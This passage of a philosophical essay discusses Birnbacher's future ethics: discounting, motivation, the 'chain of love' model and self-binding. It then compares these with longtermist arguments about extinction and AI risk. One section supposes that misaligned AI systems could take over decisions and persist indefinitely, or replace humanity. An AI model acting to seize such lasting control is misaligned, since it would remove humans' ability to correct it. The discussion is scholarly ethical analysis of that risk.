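Beard and Kaczmarek argue that present people should give priority to one another because nobody later can come back to help them. In their example, miners are trapped in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that people can pass through only from A to B. Rescuers in A can help in either shaft, but rescuers in B can help only in B. If all the rescuers cared equally about all the miners, the miners in B would get more help, so rescuers in A should give priority to their own shaft. Present people are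 in the position of those in A. The argument is reasonable for problems that later people can deal with themselves, but it fails for irreversible damage such as the loss of a species, which only people who live before it happens can prevent.

### Forecasts, remedies and cooperation

Even someone with no pure time preference must decide how uncertainty affects the duty to act. Birnbacher (2006), in *What motivates us to care for the (distant) future*, begins with the theories and scenarios behind forecasts of future risks. Some warnings turn out to be poorly founded, and he gives the examples of *Waldsterben*, the feared death of Germany's forests, and a fatal loss of oxygen from the atmosphere. He therefore thinks it partly reasonable that politicians can take twenty or thirty years to act on experts' warnings, as they did with greenhouse gases. But doubt about a forecast reduces the expected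 harm only in proportion to how much it lowers the probability. If a waste store has a one in ten chance of killing a million people, the expected number of deaths is still 100,000.

Later generations may also find remedies for the problems we leave them. *The capacity to solve problems as a rationale for intertemporal discounting* (2003) proposes a discount rate roughly equal to the rate of economic growth for "normal" problems, which growing technical, economic and social abilities should make less serious. It proposes no discount for "vital" problems, which on the best available forecast will not become less important. The distinction is sensible, though it can be hard to know in advance which problems are vital. For example, a cure for radiation sickness would make leaking nuclear waste less serious, but nobody can be sure that one will be found by a given date.

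Many long-term projects also need other people to cooperate, both now and later. One household's energy saving achieves little if nobody else joins in, and a later generation can burn the fuel that an earlier one left in the ground. If a project succeeds only when ten generations in a row continue it, and each has a 90% chance of doing so, its chance of success is about 35%. This is a reason to prefer projects that bring some benefit at each stage. It is a weaker reason to abandon restraint, since sparing a species today at least gives our successors the choice of keeping it.

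All these estimates require at least a rough probability, which people often lack for a new technology. Birnbacher's 2009 exception to the limit of foresight applies here, so a short testing record is reason enough to guard against some risk. A two-year trial, however large, can't reveal a defect that takes twenty years to appear. Even if failures would appear immediately, 300 trials without an accident are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%.

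The claim supports longer testing, gradual introduction and keeping the option to withdraw a technology. It does not settle how much to spend on precautions, because without a probability we cannot calculate the expected harm and compare it with the cost. Delay can also be dangerous. A new vaccine has a short testing record too, and people may die while it is tested for longer.

### The motivation problem

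People who accept a duty to the distant future may do nothing about it. Birnbacher calls this the motivation problem, and he divides the path from belief to behaviour into four steps. A person has to accept a rule as right, adopt it as their own, recognise the situations to which it applies, and then act. Someone may believe that it is wrong to damage the climate yet never think of their daily drive as damaging it. He adds that a strong motive for breaking a rule can also keep us from noticing that we are breaking it.

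In a 2001 survey in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, half of respondents saw a high or very high potential for catastrophe in climate change, but only 11% connected responsibility for it with their own behaviour. Hare would have doubted that such people accept the duty at all, since he thought that someone who continually fails to follow a rule hasn't really accepted it. Birnbacher agrees that accepting a moral principle brings some motivation, but thinks that competing motives usually prevail. Birnbacher's view seems fairer to a driver who feels guilty and would vote for a fuel tax but still takes the car.

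The gap is especially wide for the distant future because a sense of duty is usually weak without support from other motives. Love and sympathy depend on contact with particular people, and we can't meet or identify people in the distant future. The public will pay far more to rescue trapped miners than for safety measures that would save a larger number of unknown miners. Self-interest doesn't help much either, since later people can't punish us, and Birnbacher thinks the hope of posthumous fame motivates only a small elite, such as the poet Horace. People also lose interest in a goal if they doubt that their efforts will make a difference.

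Birnbacher suggests that discounting future welfare is mainly a matter of motivation. Someone who discounts later suffering may judge its size correctly but be less moved by it, unlike a mountaineer who underestimates the climb to a shelter. This helps to explain how Birnbacher (2003), in *Can discounting be justified*, could criticise discounting in principle yet cautiously defend it as a pragmatic option where altruism is limited. As with limits on sacrifice, the reasoning is that people may follow a rule with a low discount rate but ignore one with no discounting.

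Discounting is a crude concession, though, because it gives the least weight to the people who live latest. A cap on total sacrifice, such as 2% of national income, might be just as acceptable to the public, and it would let a government spend the money wherever it prevents the most harm.

### The chain of love

Birnbacher has more hope for indirect motives, which are aimed at something close to us but also benefit distant people. The best known is the "chain of love", an idea he takes from John Passmore. Each generation cares only about its children and grandchildren, but those descendants care about their own, so concern passes from one generation to the next. Parents also know much more about what their children need than about what people in 2300 will need.

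In Birnbacher's model, a generation's total welfare U(n) consists of its own welfare u(n), half of its children's total welfare and a quarter of its grandchildren's:

U(n) = u(n) + 0.5 U(n+1) + 0.25 U(n+2)

There are six generations, and everyone can foresee that a vital resource will run short in the fourth. The first generation can prevent this if it gives up one unit of its own welfare, for instance by investing heavily in nuclear fusion.

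| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own welfare without the investment | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total welfare without the investment | 5.94 | 5.69 | 4.38 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Own welfare with the investment | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total welfare with the investment | 7.75 | 9.25 | 8.5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The calculation starts with the last generation and works backwards. Without the investment, generation 6 has 1, generation 5 has 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and generation 4 has 1 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 2. The first generation ends up with 5.94, compared with 7.75 if it invests, so it does better by investing even though all the material benefit goes to generations 4 to 6 and it cares directly only about generations 2 and 3.

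This works because the first generation cares about its successors' total welfare, which includes their worries about their own children. If it left those worries out when considering its successors' welfare, its total would be 2 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 4.25 without the investment and 1 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 3.25 with it, so it would refuse to invest.

The result also depends on how strong the sympathy is. With factors of 0.3 and 0.15 in place of 0.5 and 0.25, the gains of the last three generations would add only about 0.68 to the first generation's total, less than the unit it gives up. Even with Birnbacher's factors, concern is weaker for more distant generations. The first generation in effect gives a weight of 0.375 to generation 4 and 0.25 to generation 6, and in a longer series the weight would fall by about 19% per generation. If a generation lasts thirty years, this is a discount rate of about 0.7%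 a year, and the weight has no lower limit like Mogensen's minimum of 1/500.

Some evidence suggests that people pass on the treatment they received. Birnbacher cites experiments by the psychologist Wade-Benzoni in which participants divided a resource between themselves and whoever came next. They were more generous if they thought the previous owner had been generous to them. Selfishness could presumably spread the same way, so one careless generation might make later ones less generous.

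Birnbacher himself calls the model "hopelessly unrealistic" insofar as it treats each generation as a uniform whole. The people who decide are politicians, economic planners and heads of families, and they differ greatly in what they can do for their successors. Rich parents mostly leave their money to children who would be well off anyway. The regions where future shortages will probably hurt most are also the least able to pay to prevent them.

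Other indirect motives don't depend on having children. Someone who loves Bach wants the music to survive, and members of a nation or church often care about its future. Birnbacher regards such loyalties as a mixed blessing, because imperialism, colonialism and world revolution have also inspired people to work for a distant goal.

### Self-binding

Since none of these motives is reliable, Birnbacher also recommends self-binding, in which people make it harder for themselves to abandon their principles later. Ulysses did this when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. Some gambling addicts have demanded a legal way to make casinos keep them out.

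Societies can do something similar through a constitution, which is harder to change than an ordinary law. Birnbacher gives two examples from the German constitution as it stood in 2006. Article 115 limited government borrowing to the amount of public investment, and Article 20a committed the state to protecting the natural environment for future generations. An independent constitutional court can hold a government to such provisions. Countries can also give some control to an outside body, as euro area members did with the European Central Bank.

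In 2009 Birnbacher also proposed ombudsmen for future generations and a right for associations to sue on their behalf. He supported a global court, and thought that even a commission that couldn't impose sanctions could do some good by publicly denouncing governments for, say, clearing rainforests. He wants research institutes and expert commissions to serve as a kind of conscience for politics, but only as advisers. In his view, giving experts executive or legislative power would violate basic democratic principles.

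The comparison with Ulysses is imperfect, because a constitution mostly binds other people. Birnbacher says that self-binding avoids the usual objections to paternalism because whoever imposes the restriction is also bound by it. That is true of the gambler, but a debt limit adopted today may stop people in fifty years from borrowing in an unforeseen emergency. Legal guarantees can also work against future generations, and he notes that established social rights make it harder for many welfare states to reduce their debts. A legislature must want a long-term rule before it will pass one, so self-binding helps mainly where people already care about the future but doubt that their concern will last.

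## Longtermism, human extinction and AI risk

### The longtermist argument

Longtermists give the distant future a much larger place in ethics than Birnbacher's practical rules do. In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt distinguish weak longtermism, on which improving the long-term future is among the key moral priorities of our time, from strong longtermism, on which it is the key priority. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) defend the strong version in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, arguing that the most important feature of what we do now is often its effects more than about a century away.

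The argument starts with a count of future people. Suppose humanity has only a 0.1% chance of surviving for the billion years that the earth will stay habitable, and that ten billion people live in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the expected number of future people is

0.001 × 10,000,000 × 10,000,000,000 = 100 trillion

This is more than 10,000 times the number alive today. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, also consider the settlement of other planets and conscious computer programs, which could raise the number to 10^45. They point out that the largest scenarios account for most of the expected number even if they are very unlikely. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to it.

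The next premise is that welfare matters equally whenever it occurs. Greaves and colleagues imagine a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two in a hundred years. They think it is clear that we should save the two. Like Birnbacher, they accept discounting future money but not future suffering.

Finally, longtermists have to show that we can predictably change the distant future. Most effects of our actions are hard to foresee beyond a few decades, but some states tend to last once they begin. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a windy putting green, where a golf ball rolls until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one persistent state. They cite an estimate that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. With 100 trillion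 people at stake, the system would save 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with mosquito nets at about $4,000.

The comparison depends heavily on the number of future people. If humanity's chance of lasting a billion years were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the asteroid system would cost $40,000 per life, and mosquito nets would do more good for the same money.

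### Why longtermists worry about AI

Greaves and colleagues think AI could produce another persistent state, even without extinction. Advanced AI systems may come to make important decisions for individuals and governments. They may also last indefinitely, because people can copy their code to new machines. If such systems had the wrong values, the damage could last as long as the systems did.

Philosophers such as Patzig recognise no duty to ensure that anyone lives in the future. Longtermists can reply that bad rule by AI systems would harm people who will live anyway. The non-identity problem weakens this reply, because a world run by AI would contain different people from one that was not. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen uses the same problem to question whether the great value of long-term improvements implies a duty to bring them about.

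In a 2020 book, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with ours, and 1 in 1,000 each from climate change and nuclear war. Johannes Kattan reproduces these estimates in *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2022) but warns that no reliable statistical analysis supports them. Still, anyone who finds them roughly right has a reason to prioritize AI over climate change, one of Birnbacher's main examples.

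Greaves and colleagues suppose that £1 billion in grants could reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%. A donation of £10,000 would then do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, whereas the best short-term charities save about four lives for the same money. The table below, calculated for comparison, varies the number of people who count. It assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone alive. The second row uses the sympathy factors from Birnbacher's "chain of love". If *W* is the total weight of all generations, including the present one, then *W* = 1 + 0.5*W* + 0.25*W*, so *W* is 4. Later generations together count three times as much as the present one, even if there are infinitely many of them.

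| People who count | Expected lives saved per £10,000 |
|---|---|
| The eight billion alive today | 0.8 |
| The same, plus equally large later generations at chain-of-love weights | 3.2 |
| One trillion future people | 100 |
| 100 trillion future people | 10,000 |

So a donor who cares only about people alive today should prefer the short-term charities, and a donor moved by the chain of love should slightly prefer them. A strong longtermist should far prefer the AI grants. However, the 0.001% figure is only an assumption. If the grants reduced the risk by 0.01%, they would save eight present lives per £10,000, which would justify them without any appeal to future ethics.

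But with 100 trillion people at stake, reducing the risk by one in 250 million would be enough to match the best charities. Nobody can measure such a small change in AI risk, or even be sure that a grant reduces the risk instead of increasing it. In 2021 Greaves and colleagues gave OpenAI as an example of an organisation working to align AI with the right values, but OpenAI also builds the kind of systems that could cause the catastrophe.

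### What Birnbacher shares with longtermists

Birnbacher accepts the main moral premises of longtermism. He rejects pure time preference, and on his total view even a painless end of humanity would be a disaster. He wrote in 2006 that most people in industrialised countries already seem to accept what Jonas called the "first commandment" of future ethics, not to endanger humanity's future existence. If he is right, longtermists need to persuade the public to spend money on preventing extinction more than they need to persuade it that extinction would be bad.

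Birnbacher also comes close to the idea of a persistent state. In his 2009 lecture, he observed that the word "irreversible" already refers to all future generations, because an extinct species or an exhausted raw material is lost to every one of them. He limits responsibility to what we can foresee. Nobody can foresee how people will live in the year 10,000, but we can foresee that a species that dies out today will still be missing then. The same is true of humanity, so this limit gives him no reason to ignore human extinction.

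Conscious machines would be a harder case for Birnbacher. In 2009 he described the loss of "conscious life" as the disaster, but the practical norms in his 1988 book protect humanity and the higher animals. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. If happy machines replaced humanity, a total utilitarian would have to count the machines' happiness and might conclude that the world had lost nothing overall. The people replaced would surely object, and their suffering would count, but it could be small compared with the welfare of trillions of machines.

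### How much people must do

Greaves and colleagues hold that we are morally required to help the long-term future, though they accept that we need not always do what is best. You may refuse to wade into a pond for a child's football because you want to keep your clothes dry, but you must go in if she is drowning. They propose that we must do what is best when it is much better than the alternatives and requires little more sacrifice from us. They think that preventing pandemics or extinction resembles the drowning case.

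The principle is less demanding than it sounds, since a donor who moves £10,000 from one charity to another gives up nothing extra. Birnbacher's limits concern how much people should give up, so he could accept the principle and keep the limits. In 2006 he cited the "low cost hypothesis", which holds that people follow principles of conservation more readily the less it costs them. An asteroid defence system for $20 billion would cost about $2.50 per person alive, so the hypothesis suggests that people would accept it more readily than giving up a profitable technology.

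The two sides disagree about large sacrifices. Some philosophers hold that when enough is at stake, our ordinary freedom to put our own lives first becomes insignificant, and we ought to do what is best. Mogensen calls this the Stakes Principle and rejects it. If 100 trillion lives are always at stake, the principle would leave people very little of that freedom.

Birnbacher can resist this conclusion without claiming that people have a right to put themselves first. He sets his limit for practical reasons, and people may ignore an excessive demand even if the stakes are astronomical. A longtermist could answer that governments can tax people instead of relying on goodwill, but this works only as long as voters accept the tax. If a government could force people to make much larger sacrifices without losing their cooperation, Birnbacher's practical reason for the limit would no longer apply.

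In *Longtermism and its Limits* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Jordan Walters asks what strong longtermists should say about the dead. Funerals in the United States bring in over $39 billion a year, which could instead pay for research on preventing catastrophes. Walters imagines a pill that would end grief and free us to care about future generations, and thinks most of us would refuse it. That refusal would be good evidence that people value remembrance, but not that they are right to spend so much on it.

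Birnbacher has a utilitarian reason to refuse the pill. In 2009 he recommended cultivating a sense of community across time that includes both gratitude towards past generations and obligations to future ones. If the two attitudes support each other, a person who stopped caring about the dead might also care less about the unborn. This argument would justify continuing to hold funerals, though perhaps less expensive ones.

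### Whether the effort would be wasted

Birnbacher warned in 2006 that acting for the future risks "squandering moral resources on projects that fail" for reasons beyond the agent's control. On the estimate that Greaves and colleagues use, the asteroid system, for example, has only a one-in-two-million chance of preventing an extinction this century. People who need to believe that their efforts make a difference may find it hard to stay committed to such a project.

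Longtermists would reply that a precaution isn't wasted if the danger never arrives, just as a fire extinguisher isn't wasted if the house never burns. As a utilitarian, Birnbacher should accept this as a claim about what would be best. His warning is stronger as a claim about motivation, since people who have supported several failed projects may refuse to support the next one. Greaves and colleagues suggest funding more research, or saving money in a fund that pays out when a good opportunity comes. This reduces the risk of backing the wrong project now, but a fund depends on later trustees, who may not share the founders' aims.

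Part of the motivation problem does not apply to AI risk. Ord's estimate covers the next hundred years, so the possible victims include people alive today and their children. Birnbacher left overlapping generations out of his 2006 discussion because he thought the problem was less acute for them. We also could not count on later people to remedy an AI catastrophe, since they might not exist or might no longer be in control. Nuclear waste that leaks only in the distant future would not harm people alive today or their children, and later people might be able to find a remedy.

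The Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022) compares AI to the Bermuda Triangle, which a ship's crew have reason to fear because other ships have vanished there, although nobody knows why. Birnbacher's claim about new technologies fits this case well because it lets people guard against a danger they cannot yet describe. His 1988 norm against creating additional irreversible risks is harder to apply. *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German discussion paper by Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015), rejects a ban on all risky AI research because the work would move to countries with lower safety standards. It recommends international collaboration on the model of CERN, the particle physics laboratory. A utilitarian who shared this forecast would also have to reject the ban, since it does no good if it only moves the danger elsewhere.

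In *Prognostic uncertainty and accountability, moral uncertainty and ‘value lock-in’*, Hainz (2025) asks on what basis we can hold policymakers accountable when they could hardly have predicted the long-term effects of their decisions. Birnbacher's account suggests judging them by the precautions they took, given what they knew. This is fairer than judging them by results, but it would be hard to enforce for AI while experts disagree about which precautions are adequate.

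### Citations between the two literatures

Birnbacher's name comes up among longtermists. In *"Longtermismus" (longtermism eingedeutscht)*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone starting a translation project offered €50 for the best German word for "longtermism". One commenter pointed out that German-speaking philosophers had published on *Zukunftsethik* (future ethics) for decades, and credited Birnbacher with developing a utilitarian future ethics in 1988 and introducing the term *Langzeitverantwortung* (long-term responsibility). The commenter admitted to not having read any of the books, so the comment is weak evidence that Birnbacher coined the word.

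Another commenter objected that a term linked to Birnbacher would leave out non-utilitarian values and make people more likely to confuse longtermism with utilitarianism. This is a reasonable worry, since there are non-utilitarian forms of longtermism. In 2025, Richard Friedrich Runge derived one from Aristotelian virtue ethics, arguing that a good human being must be disposed to respond to threats to the survival of the species.

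Writers on existential risk and AI seem to cite Birnbacher rarely, if at all. Mannino and colleagues list 115 references, including works by Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer, but none by Birnbacher or Jonas, although the paper is in German and concerns dangers to the whole species. Augustine Akah's article on AI and the collapse of civilisation, in the second of the two *Intergenerational Justice Review* issues, cites Bostrom, Ord and Yudkowsky but not Birnbacher. Hainz cites MacAskill and Yudkowsky but not Birnbacher, and Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley do not cite him either. Birnbacher's 2009 lecture cites neither Parfit nor Bostrom, and its examples are population, raw materials, species, nuclear waste and the climate. A chapter he wrote on motivation deals with climate policy.

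The two fields have had at least one editor in common. Jörg Tremmel edited the 2006 *Handbook of Intergenerational Justice*, which contains a chapter by Birnbacher with the same title as the 2009 lecture, and he is also chief editor of the *Intergenerational Justice Review*. In the journal's first issue on existential risk, he and his co-editors wrote that research on intergenerational justice "rarely" makes a connection to the literature on risk. A few reference lists are not enough to rule out that someone writing about AI risk has used Birnbacher's work. On this evidence, his link to the subject is indirect, since he defended some of the same premises as longtermists but there is no sign that they took them from him.
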